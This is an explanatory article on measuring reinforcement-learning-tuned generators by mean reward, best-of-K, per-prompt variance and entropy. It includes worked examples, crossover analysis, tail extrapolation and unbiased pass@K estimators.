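# Best-of-K, mean reward and variance as measures of generators fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

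## What do mean reward, best-of-K, variance and entropy measure?

Researchers compare generators by mean reward, best-of-K, per-prompt variance and entropy. A generator is a model that draws an output at random for a given prompt, such as a language model that writes programs or an image model that turns captions into pictures. The same prompt usually produces different outputs on different requests, so scoring them gives a spread of scores for that prompt. Mean reward is the average of that spread, best-of-K depends on its highest scores, and variance measures its width. Entropy describes the outputs themselves rather than their scores. Two generators can tie on one of these measures and differ widely on another, which makes it harder to choose between two training methods.

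### Generators, rewards and fine-tuning

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. An unlucky pick early on can make the whole solution wrong, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another. In reinforcement learning, the usual term for such a generator is "policy".

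The reward is a number that rates an output. Some rewards come from a checker and are always 0 or 1, depending, for example, on whether a program passes its tests. Others come from a scorer and can take any value on a scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a scorer for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries, recorded which one each person preferred (their public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons), and trained a separate "reward model" to predict the preference. This model could then score any new summary, but it only approximated human judgement. Light optimisation against an early version produced summaries that people liked better, but under heavy optimisation the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Mean reward and best-of-K are calculated from the scores, so any such fault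 in the scorer affects them too.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts from a model that already works passably, the base model, and adjusts it to raise expected reward, which is the average reward over all the outputs the generator might draw, weighted by probability. The training program draws outputs, scores them, makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and repeats this with fresh outputs. Researchers have long worried that this training might narrow a generator. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the generator drifted away from the base model, partly to keep it from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

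A common method today is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of outputs (64 in that work). It calculates each output's credit by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an output's credit therefore depends entirely on how it compares with other outputs for the same prompt. If all eight outputs are right, or all eight are wrong,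 every credit is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to training. GRPO therefore needs rewards to vary between outputs for the same prompt, whether or not that variation is also used as a measure.

### The four measures in words

Researchers compare two training methods on validation prompts, which are kept out of training. For each prompt, they draw several outputs from the generator trained with each method.

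Mean reward is the expected reward of a single output, averaged over the prompts. It suits a product that shows the user one answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, mean reward is the expected share of correct answers, known in code generation as pass@1.

Best-of-K matters more than mean reward to someone who can generate several outputs and tell which is best. It is the expected highest reward among K independent outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. (Many authors write N for K, and some call the measure max@K.) When rewards are 0 or 1, it becomes pass@K, the chance that at least one of K outputs is correct. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how best-of-K changes with K. It equals mean reward at K = 1, never falls as K grows, and approaches the highest reward the generator can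 reach on the prompt. At large K, it depends mostly on the upper tail, the highest-reward part of the reward distribution. Two generators with the same mean reward can therefore differ considerably in how much they gain from extra tries.

Per-prompt variance measures how much the reward varies when a user runs the same prompt repeatedly. It is the average squared distance of a prompt's rewards from their mean, averaged over all prompts. It is easy to confuse with between-prompt variance, which is the variance of the prompts' means and reflects how much the prompts differ in difficulty. Low per-prompt variance does not by itself mean that a generator is good, since a generator that fails every time has a variance of zero.

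Entropy measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over tokens or whole outputs, regardless of reward. A generator that always returns the same text has zero entropy, and one that produces random characters has very high entropy but is useless. So we can't judge whether a generator's entropy is good or bad without also looking at one of the other measures.

Renard, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tracked all four measures together in *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training*. The generator received the first eight tokens of a story and a later passage of 64 tokens, and had to write eight tokens to join them. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen copy of the base model gave to the joined text. Every 50 training steps, they drew eight outputs for each of 128 validation stories and recorded the mean reward, the best of the eight, the variance among the eight, and the entropy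 per token. They compared plain GRPO with their own variant, Frost, which replaces some of the sampled outputs during training with edited versions that score higher.

Over five training runs of each method, GRPO and Frost reached similar mean rewards, with GRPO slightly ahead in some cases. Frost had higher best-of-8 rewards throughout, along with higher entropy and much higher variance. Mean reward alone would have made the methods look about equal. The result shows that two real training methods given the same number of forward passes through the scoring model can have similar mean rewards but different best-of-8 rewards. It comes from one task with a rather unusual reward, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

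### An example with ten prompts

A made-up case with ten prompts and rewards of 0 or 1 illustrates the split. Generator A always solves six of the prompts and never solves the other four. Generator B solves each prompt half the time.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (pass@1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Pass@8 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Per-prompt variance | 0 | 0.25 |
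| Between-prompt variance | 0.24 | 0 |

With one try per prompt, A is ahead. More tries don't help A, because every try on a given prompt has the same result. B fails each try with probability 0.5, so it succeeds at least once in two tries with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996. B overtakes A at K = 2. A value of K at which the lead changes is called a crossover.

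A 0/1 reward with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A's rewards vary only from prompt to prompt, while B's vary only between samples for the same prompt.

The table omits entropy because it can't be determined from the rewards alone. A could return the same solution word for word each time, or word it differently each time, without changing any number in the table. B must have some entropy, since it can produce both right and wrong outputs on each prompt.

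Generator A is better for a product that shows its first output. A programmer who can run eight candidates through a reliable set of tests would do far better with B, which will solve nearly all ten problems while A still solves six. B's gain depends entirely on the tests. Without a way to recognise a correct program, the programmer would have to pick one of the eight at random, and B's expected score would fall back to 0.50, below A's.

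Real generators lie somewhere between the two. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three sample problems on which a single output from its model passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At least one of ten independent tries would pass about 84% of the time on the second problem, and at least one of a hundred would pass only about 39% of the time on the third. Across the three problems, the mean reward is 0.36 and pass@100 is about 0.80. Most of that gap comes from the second problem, which the model usually fails on a single try but almost always solves within a hundred.

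### Where the measures come from

Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with tests. They took pass@k from 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues explained that pass@k assumes an oracle that uses the tests to pick the best sample. They also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how far the draws stray from the most probable tokens, depended on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

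Best-of-N came into this literature separately, as a way to use a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from a generator that had had no reinforcement learning, kept the one with the highest score, and had people judge it. They wanted to know how good a summary gets when one selects hard for a given score. Selecting by ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner, and at a lower quality, than selecting by their reward models did. They called best-of-N inefficient, and it does throw away all but one of the outputs. Still, at equal average reward, people found the summaries from best-of-N about as good as those from the generator that Stiennon and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Renard and colleagues use the same operation for a different purpose when they plot best-of-8 over the course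 of training. They hold the scorer fixed and measure how good the generator is.

### One answer or several

Mean reward would be enough for most purposes if everybody drew one output and used it. But *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard to sample several independent outputs in parallel and take the majority answer, or the best one when a verifier is available. (The paper itself studies agents that share notes while they work, whereas best-of-K as defined here covers only independent tries.) *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a mismatch between deployment, where developers increasingly sample N responses and return the best, and training, where the usual objective is still the mean reward of one response. Ramasubramanian and colleagues add that the mismatch can get worse as training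 continues. Once training has made a rare, excellent output improbable enough, it seldom turns up in later samples, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

Saving memory is one reason for the change. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model make eight parallel attempts at programming problems and used tests, some of them written by a model, to select among the results. With about a quarter of the memory, the small model essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of four benchmarks and beat it on the other three. Comparing the two models on single attempts would not have shown this.

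Ordinary users can also generate several responses to one task with OpenAI's current coding agent, also named Codex, and "pick the best approach", according to an announcement quoted in a forum post, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting for the cloud version that allows one to four attempts, with a default of one. Mean reward is the right measure of what a user gets at the default, and best-of-4 is the right measure for a user who requests four attempts and can tell which is best.

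## How can a lower mean go with a higher best-of-K?

A generator with a lower mean reward can have a higher best-of-K if its best outputs are good enough. How large K must be depends on the shape of the reward distribution for each prompt. The variance describes only part of that shape, so it predicts best-of-K exactly in a few special cases and poorly in others.

### Best-of-K as a weighted average

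Suppose we sort a very large number of outputs for one prompt from lowest reward to highest, and let r(u) be the reward at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Then r(0.5) is the median reward, and a tenth of outputs score above r(0.9). Statisticians call r the quantile function, and it is often written as Q(u). Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, use this function to write best-of-K as a single integral.

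Their proof treats drawing an output at random as picking a position u uniformly at random and reading off its reward r(u), which gives the same distribution of rewards. Drawing K outputs then corresponds to picking K positions independently. Since the reward never falls as the position rises, the best of the K outputs is the one at the highest position.

The highest position lies at or below u only when all K positions do. Each one does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability uᴷ. The derivative of uᴷ is K uᴷ⁻¹, and this is the probability density of the highest position. Averaging the reward over that density gives

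best-of-K = ∫₀¹ r(u) · K uᴷ⁻¹ du

Best-of-K is therefore a weighted average of all the rewards the generator can earn on the prompt. At K = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere and the formula gives the mean. At K = 8, the weight is 8 at the top and about 0.06 at the median. This table shows the share of the total weight on each part of the line.

| Part of the reward distribution | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
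|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| From the median to the 90th percentile | 40% | 56% | 42.7% | 3.4% |
| Top tenth | 10% | 19% | 57.0% | 96.6% |

To compare two generators, we can subtract one integral from the other. Let Δ(u) be the first generator's reward at position u minus the second's, averaged over the prompts. Wang and Ying's first theorem is that

first generator's lead at best-of-K = ∫₀¹ Δ(u) · K uᴷ⁻¹ du

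If Δ is positive everywhere, the first generator leads at every K, so a crossover requires Δ to change sign. Suppose the first generator is better up to some position and worse above it. Going from K to K + 1 multiplies the weight by an amount proportional to u, which always moves weight towards the top. If the first generator leads on the mean, it will therefore lose its lead as K grows and never regain it. Wang and Ying found this pattern in several fine-tuned image generators, whose typical outputs had improved while their rarest, best ones had become worse.

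The positions have to be within a single prompt. Pooling Generator A's rewards from all ten prompts in the earlier example would give 60% ones and 40% zeros, and the formula would then give a best-of-8 of 0.999. The true value is 0.60, because A always solves six of the prompts and never solves the other four, however many tries it gets.

### What variance contributes

With two tries, we can say exactly how much the spread of rewards is worth. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. Applying this to two independent rewards for the same prompt and taking expectations gives

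best-of-2 = mean + half the expected absolute gap between two draws

When rewards are 0 or 1, the gap between two tries is 1 if one succeeds and the other fails, and 0 otherwise. For a prompt with success probability p, the expected gap is therefore 2p(1 − p). Half of that is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the reward. So pass@2 minus pass@1 equals the variance for each prompt, and the average difference over prompts equals the average per-prompt variance. For example, generator B's pass@2 of 0.75 is its pass@1 of 0.50 plus its variance of 0.25.

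Beyond two tries, the variance becomes a worse guide to the gain from extra tries, even for 0/1 rewards. Try number K + 1 helps only if the first K tries fail and it succeeds, which happens with probability p(1 − p)ᴷ. A second try therefore raises the chance of success by the variance, which is 0.25 for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 0.09 for one with p = 0.1. But compared with a single try, 32 tries raise the chance by 0.50 on the first prompt and by 0.87 on the second. The variance is highest for prompts that the generator solves half the time, and on those a few tries already bring the chance of success close to 1.

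Differences in difficulty between prompts also matter. For 0/1 rewards with an overall mean of μ, the per-prompt variance and the between-prompt variance always add up to μ(1 − μ). If two generators have the same mean, the one whose success rates differ more from prompt to prompt must have less per-prompt variance, and so a lower pass@2. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, extend this to larger K. Writing V for the between-prompt variance, they prove that

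average pass@K ≤ 1 − ((1 − μ)² + V)^(K/2)

The two sides are equal at K = 2. A larger V lowers the right-hand side at every K, so Dang and colleagues recommend reducing "variance", by which they mean V. Their advice is therefore consistent with the finding that per-prompt variance raises pass@2.

Dang and colleagues also tracked V while fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on worked solutions to maths problems. They sampled 100 answers to each test problem. As training went on, the average success rate rose, but the model came to solve more and more problems either almost always or almost never. V went up, and pass@K at larger K went down. They say the increase in V directly explains the drop. The identity supports this at K = 2, but at larger K their bound can be very loose. For Generator A, with μ = 0.60 and V = 0.24, it allows a pass@8 of up to 0.974, while the true value is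 0.60. At large K, counting the prompts whose success rate is close to zero is more informative, since those are the ones that still fail after many tries.

### A crossover between two normal generators

Graded rewards sometimes follow a roughly normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, also called Gaussian. In that case, two numbers per prompt are enough to work out best-of-K for every K:

best-of-K = mean + c_K × standard deviation

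Here c_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for c_K, which a computer can evaluate numerically. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴ for K from 2 to 100 million. c_K grows slowly, from 0.56 at K = 2 to 2.07 at K = 32 and about 3.24 at K = 1,000.

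Suppose on a given prompt Generator C has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and Generator D has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

| K | c_K | Best-of-K, Generator C | Best-of-K, Generator D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.728 | 0.668 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.751 | 0.724 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
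| 32 | 2.07 | 0.803 | 0.848 |

D has a higher best-of-K than C once c_K exceeds the difference in their means divided by the difference in their standard deviations, which is 0.10 / 0.07, or about 1.43. At K = 8, c_K is 1.424 and C is still ahead by less than a thousandth. D is ahead from K = 9 onwards.

The quantile functions of C and D cross at u = 0.92. C's output is better at every position below that, so D's is better only in the top 8% of the line. D still has the higher best-of-nine, because the highest of nine random positions falls in the top 8% about half the time, and D's advantage there grows quickly towards the top.

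If rewards are normally distributed, the more variable generator always has the higher best-of-K once K is large enough, but the K required can be impractical. If C's lead in mean reward were 0.20 instead of 0.10, with the same standard deviations, the crossover would move from K = 9 to about K = 280. Because c_K grows so slowly, a modest change in the means can greatly change the K at which the generators cross.

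When rewards are averaged over prompts, the formula uses the average of the prompts' standard deviations, which the average variance doesn't determine. Suppose one generator has a standard deviation of 0.10 on every prompt, and another has 0.141 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both have an average variance of 0.01, but the expected best of eight exceeds the mean reward by 0.142 for the first generator and 0.101 for the second.

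The same arithmetic can apply within a single generator's outputs. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat correct and incorrect answers as two groups competing for the top score from an imperfect reward model. They show that when rewards are normally distributed, incorrect answers can be chosen most of the time if their scores vary enough, even when their mean score is lower. In that case, best-of-K reward would keep rising as K grows, while the chosen answers became less accurate.

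### Equal variance, different best-of-8

When rewards aren't normally distributed, two generators can have the same mean, variance and best-of-2 but differ widely at best-of-8. For example, suppose generator P scores 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, while generator Q scores 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2.

| Measure | Generator P | Generator Q |
|---|---|---|
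| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.644 | 0.596 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.816 | 0.600 |

P usually scores 0.4 but has a 0.2 chance of scoring 0.9 on each try. The probability that at least one of eight tries scores 0.9 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83, so P's expected best-of-8 is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.83 ≈ 0.816. Q usually scores 0.6, with an occasional poor output. Two tries nearly always include a 0.6, and further tries can't improve on that because 0.6 is Q's maximum score.

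The two distributions are mirror images, since subtracting each of P's scores from 1 gives Q's scores. Mirroring a distribution doesn't change its variance or the expected gap between two draws, and the unchanged gap is why best-of-2 can't separate P from Q. The distributions differ in skew, with P's long tail pointing upwards and Q's pointing downwards. Best-of-3 is the first measure in the table to show this difference.

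The normal formula would give 0.785 as the best-of-8 of both generators, which is a little too low for P and much too high for Q.

Variance does limit how much extra tries can add. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the quantile formula shows that best-of-K can exceed the mean by at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations. At K = 8 this limit is about 1.81 standard deviations, which is 0.36 for both P and Q. The actual gains are 0.316 for P and 0.10 for Q. Variance doesn't set a useful minimum, because making the poor outputs rarer and correspondingly worse can bring the gain as close to zero as one likes while keeping the variance the same.

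A fall in variance during training is therefore also hard to interpret without looking at the rewards themselves. Removing Q's poor outputs, so that Q always scored 0.6, would raise the mean to 0.60, reduce the variance to zero and leave best-of-8 unchanged. Removing P's excellent outputs would also reduce the variance to zero, but it would lower the mean to 0.40 and halve best-of-8.

When answers can be checked, two generators can also have the same mean and variance but differ in best-of-K because of how their success rates vary across prompts. Suppose one generator solves 80% of prompts with probability 0.4 and the rest with probability 0.9, while another solves 80% with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.1. Both have a pass@1 of 0.50, a per-prompt variance of 0.21 and a pass@2 of 0.71. But pass@8 is 0.987 for the first and 0.913 for the second. The second does worse because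 pass@8 depends mainly on the hardest prompts, and it often fails all eight attempts on those.

### Predicting large K from a few samples

Measuring best-of-128 directly takes at least 128 outputs per prompt. Since best-of-K at large K depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the reward distribution, one could instead draw fewer outputs, fit a curve to the best of them and extrapolate. Li and colleagues, who described the mismatch between training for the mean and deploying with best-of-N, do this. They assume that the upper part of each prompt's reward distribution follows a normal curve, but the rest can have almost any shape.

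In their default setting, the method uses the top quarter of the rewards, and the assumption covers the top half. Call the mean and standard deviation of the top quarter M and S. On a standard normal curve, the top quarter has a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The expected maximum of 128 standard normal draws is about 2.59, which lies (2.59 − 1.27)/0.49, or about 2.69, of these smaller standard deviations above the top quarter's mean. The prediction is therefore

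best-of-128 ≈ M + 2.69 × S

With 64 outputs for a prompt, M and S are calculated from the best 16. For a different number of tries K, c_K replaces 2.59.

The paper's first lemma shows that if M and S are known exactly and the top half is normal, the formula's error is at most a constant times 0.5ᴷ. The bottom half can affect the result only when all K draws land in it, which is very unlikely at large K. In practice, most of the error comes from estimating M and S from a small sample and from assuming that the top half is normal.

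The same researchers had introduced the idea a few months before in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026). They took two partly written answers to a competition maths problem, had a small Llama model complete each one many times, and collected 5,000 reward-model scores for each. A normal curve fitted to all the scores had an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.985 for one answer and 0.971 for the other. A curve fitted to only the top 20% had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999. In nine further examples, the main body of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% still looked normal.

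They proved that, if the assumption holds, the estimation error is at most proportional to √(log K / m), where m is the number of outputs sampled, plus a term that becomes negligible at large K. Increasing K from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the first term by only about 40%, and sampling four times as many outputs halves it.

They then used the predictions to allocate a sampling budget. Their program wrote several 100-token openings for each problem, sampled some completions of each, and used the remaining budget on the opening with the highest predicted best-of-N. With 500 samples per problem on 30 competition problems, the best rewards added up to 91.2, compared with 61.5 when the program chose the opening with the highest mean reward. This is good evidence that the upper tail is a better guide than the mean when only the best output counts, but weaker evidence that the predicted scores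 are accurate, since choosing well requires only ranking the openings roughly correctly. Some of the curves were also fitted to only about two scores, because at a budget of 100 each opening got 20 completions and the method fits its curve to the top tenth of them.

Li and colleagues later checked the fit to a normal distribution on 500 prompts, with 256 outputs for each. Between the 80th and 99th percentiles, the median R² was about 0.98 for both the base and fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence for a normal tail, because a perfectly exponential tail, which thins out more slowly, would score 0.99 over the same range, and even a flat distribution would score 0.94. The choice between a normal and an exponential tail matters for extrapolation. If one fits an exponential tail to a normal curve over that range and extends both to K = 1,000, their predictions differ by about 0.7 standard deviations.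 The check also leaves out everything above the 99th percentile, where the best of 128 outputs falls 72% of the time.

Rewards with a ceiling can't be normally distributed, because a normal curve has no upper limit. If rewards can't exceed 1 and a generator has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the normal formula predicts a best-of-10 slightly above 1. Real best-of-K scores level off near the ceiling, and a generator that starts behind can catch up because the leader has little room left to improve. Wang and Ying saw the lead of fine-tuned image generators shrink in this way on a text-rendering task, though it stayed positive.

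Rewards of 0 or 1 have no smooth tail to fit. Li and colleagues leave such rewards to future work, along with methods that adapt to other tail shapes. With these rewards, estimating best-of-K depends entirely on estimating each prompt's success probability, which is hardest to do when that probability is small.

Rare breakthroughs cause the same difficulty with graded rewards. If one output in a thousand uses a much better approach and scores far above all the others, a sample of 64 will contain no such output about 94% of the time, and a curve fitted to that sample will not reflect the higher scores. But a batch of 1,000 will contain at least one such output about 63% of the time, so the curve's prediction for best-of-1,000 could be far too low.

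## How are the metrics computed on validation prompts?

One set of scored outputs is enough to compute mean reward, best-of-K and per-prompt variance. If the set has more outputs per prompt than the largest K of interest, best-of-K can be estimated without fitting a curve and extrapolating. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes come from settings chosen before sampling or from averaging in the wrong order.

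### The procedure

1. Before looking at any results, fix the validation prompts, the sampling temperature, the limit on output length, the values of K to report and the number n of outputs per prompt.
2. Draw n independent outputs for each prompt from each generator.
3. Score every output with the same scorer and save the individual rewards.
4. For each prompt separately, calculate the mean, best-of-K and variance of its n rewards.
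5. Average each measure over the prompts, giving every prompt the same weight.

n should be well above K. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem and reported pass@K for K up to 100. Saving the individual rewards makes it possible to calculate best-of-K for another K later without drawing anything new. (Entropy also needs the token probabilities, so it's worth saving those too.)

The variance for a prompt is the sum of its rewards' squared distances from their mean, divided by n − 1. Dividing by n would underestimate the generator's true variance, by an average of 12.5% at n = 8, because the rewards tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the generator's true mean.

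### Estimating best-of-K

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and c of the n outputs are correct. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the standard estimate is

pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

The best-of-K estimate is one minus the fraction of size-K subsets that contain no correct output. If K = 4 and two of eight outputs are correct, 15 of the 70 subsets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.786.

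Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend this to graded rewards. Sort the n rewards from lowest to highest and call the i-th lowest rᵢ. It is the highest reward in a subset only if the other K − 1 members all come from the i − 1 rewards below it, and there are C(i − 1, K − 1) ways to choose those. Averaging the highest reward over all subsets therefore gives

best-of-K = sum over i from K to n of rᵢ · C(i − 1, K − 1) / C(n, K)

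For example, suppose the eight outputs for one prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and K = 4.

| Reward | Subsets of four in which it is the highest | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 0.500 |

The weighted sum is 53.9/70, so the estimated best-of-4 is 0.770. The mean reward of the same outputs is 0.4625 and their variance is 0.071. If only outputs scoring at least 0.7 counted as correct, two of the eight would qualify, and their weights would add up to 55/70, or 0.786. This equals the pass@4 above because the 0/1 formula is a special case of the graded one.

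The binomial coefficients quickly become very large (C(200, 100) has 59 digits), so both papers give code that cancels common factors instead of calculating the coefficients. By hand, one can start with a weight of K/n for the highest reward, then multiply the weight of the i-th lowest reward by (i − K)/(i − 1) to get the weight of the reward below it. In the example, the first two weights are 0.5 and 0.5 × 4/7 ≈ 0.286.

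### Why average over every subset?

An estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any K of the n independent outputs are K independent tries, so the expected value of their highest reward is best-of-K. Averaging over all subsets of K outputs doesn't change that expected value, even though the subsets overlap.

Drawing more than K outputs reduces the noise. The highest reward among four outputs picked at random from the eight above would be 0.9 half the time, but could be as low as 0.4. Chen and colleagues warn that drawing only K outputs and counting the problems solved can have high variance for this reason.

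The gain is easy to calculate for 0/1 rewards. If a generator solves a prompt with probability 0.1, its true pass@8 on that prompt is 0.570. The table gives the standard deviation of the pass@8 estimate for that single prompt.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Standard deviation of estimated pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.15 |

Splitting the 64 outputs into eight separate batches of eight and averaging the results would also give an unbiased estimate, but its standard deviation would be about 0.175. Using every subset is more precise and requires no additional outputs.

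Pass@K has no unbiased estimate from fewer than K outputs. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a theorem of Kolmogorov's. Pass@K is a polynomial of degree K in the success probability, and n outputs allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree n or less. Estimating pass@16 from eight outputs therefore requires assuming something about the shape of the distribution, as Li and colleagues do for graded rewards.

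### A steadier estimate with some bias

The problem of estimating an expected maximum from a limited sample arose earlier in hyperparameter search, where researchers train a model many times with different settings and report the best result. A reader with a smaller budget wants to know what to expect from fewer runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators for this in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. All three take sets of K scores from the n available and average the sets' highest scores, but they differ in which sets they count.

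| Sets counted | Best-of-4 in the example | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score appears twice | 0.770 | none | highest |
| Scores may repeat, and each order counts separately | 0.727 | downwards | middle |
| Scores may repeat, and order is ignored | 0.696 | furthest downwards | lowest |

The first is the estimator described above. The other two come out too low because a repeated score wastes a try.

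Dodge and colleagues simulated 10,000 searches of 30 runs each, drawing accuracies from a roughly normal distribution. They measured mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which includes both bias and variance. The middle estimator had the lowest error.

They then tested how often each estimator would lead someone to choose the wrong model. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model on a sentiment task, and the convolutional network was better on the full results. They then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 trials for each model and checked which model each estimator ranked higher. The unbiased estimator ranked the worse model first most often and the middle estimator least often, so they recommend the middle one.

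That advice only partly applies to comparing generators. The test used K = n, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. A hyperparameter search also yields only one set of scores, whereas a validation run averages over many prompts, which reduces random error but not bias.

For 0/1 rewards, the middle estimator equals 1 − (1 − c/n)ᴷ, which Chen and colleagues show to be biased. On the prompt with a success probability of 0.1, with n = 64 and K = 8, it is about 0.02 too low on average. This bias is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.15 on a single prompt, but averaging over 500 such prompts reduces the standard deviation to below 0.007 and leaves the bias at about 0.02.

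The bias also differs between generators. It is zero for Generator A, whose rewards never vary on a given prompt, but not for Generator B. So the shortcut understates the score of Generator B, which gains from extra tries, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the error. The unbiased estimator is the better choice with hundreds of prompts, though there is a case for the middle estimator when there are only a handful of prompts and K is close to n.

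Many published results include a point at K = n. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports best-of-32 from 32 responses per problem, and Renard and colleagues took the best of eight from eight outputs. Wang and Ying drew 128 images per prompt and plotted best-of-K up to K = 128. These estimates are unbiased, but they use only the top output for each prompt, and for graded rewards or hard prompts they are usually the noisiest on the curve. It therefore helps to check whether a conclusion also holds at a smaller K. In Wang and Ying's test on complex captions, the conventionally fine-tuned generators were already behind their base models at K = 64, so the reversal doesn't depend on the estimate at K = 128.

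### Pooling variance across prompts

A common mistake is to put the outputs for all the prompts into one list and take its variance. By the law of total variance, the two kinds of variance add up for any rewards, not only for rewards of 0 or 1:

pooled variance = per-prompt variance + between-prompt variance

| | Per-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
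| Generator B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two generators have almost the same pooled variability, which hides the difference a user would see when repeating a prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits variance into within-question and between-question parts to work out how precise a benchmark score is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these parts prediction variance and data variance, and applies the same split to the difference between two models' scores.

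Between-prompt variance needs its own correction because each prompt's observed mean contains sampling noise. This noise inflates the variance of those means by the average per-prompt variance divided by n. With eight outputs per prompt, B's observed success rates would have an expected variance of 0.25/8, or about 0.03, even though every prompt is equally hard for B. Subtracting the average sample variance divided by n removes this excess.

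### Averaging different scales

Rewards from different scorers should rarely be averaged together, because their scales can differ. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, a one-point change on the second affects the average as much as the largest possible change on the first. The problem is worse for variance, since multiplying rewards by 100 multiplies their variance by 10,000. Wang and Ying avoid this by reporting caption accuracy, text rendering and a learned preference score separately.

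Dividing each generator's rewards by their own standard deviation isn't a good fix, because it removes the differences in spread being measured. If a single number is necessary, the same fixed conversion should apply to every generator.

Even when scores are on a common scale, their average depends on how they are weighted. Zhang and Zhang tested a 4-billion-parameter model on five sets of maths problems and reported an average accuracy of 57.0%, giving every problem equal weight. Weighting the five sets equally would lower the average to 40.7%, mainly because the two hardest sets would count for much more. Either choice is defensible if the researchers make it before seeing the results.

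### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the generator, and researchers often report the one that scores highest on the validation prompts. That score is too high on average, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that noise raised. Best-of-K sampling also raises scores by taking a maximum, but here part of the increase is measurement error.

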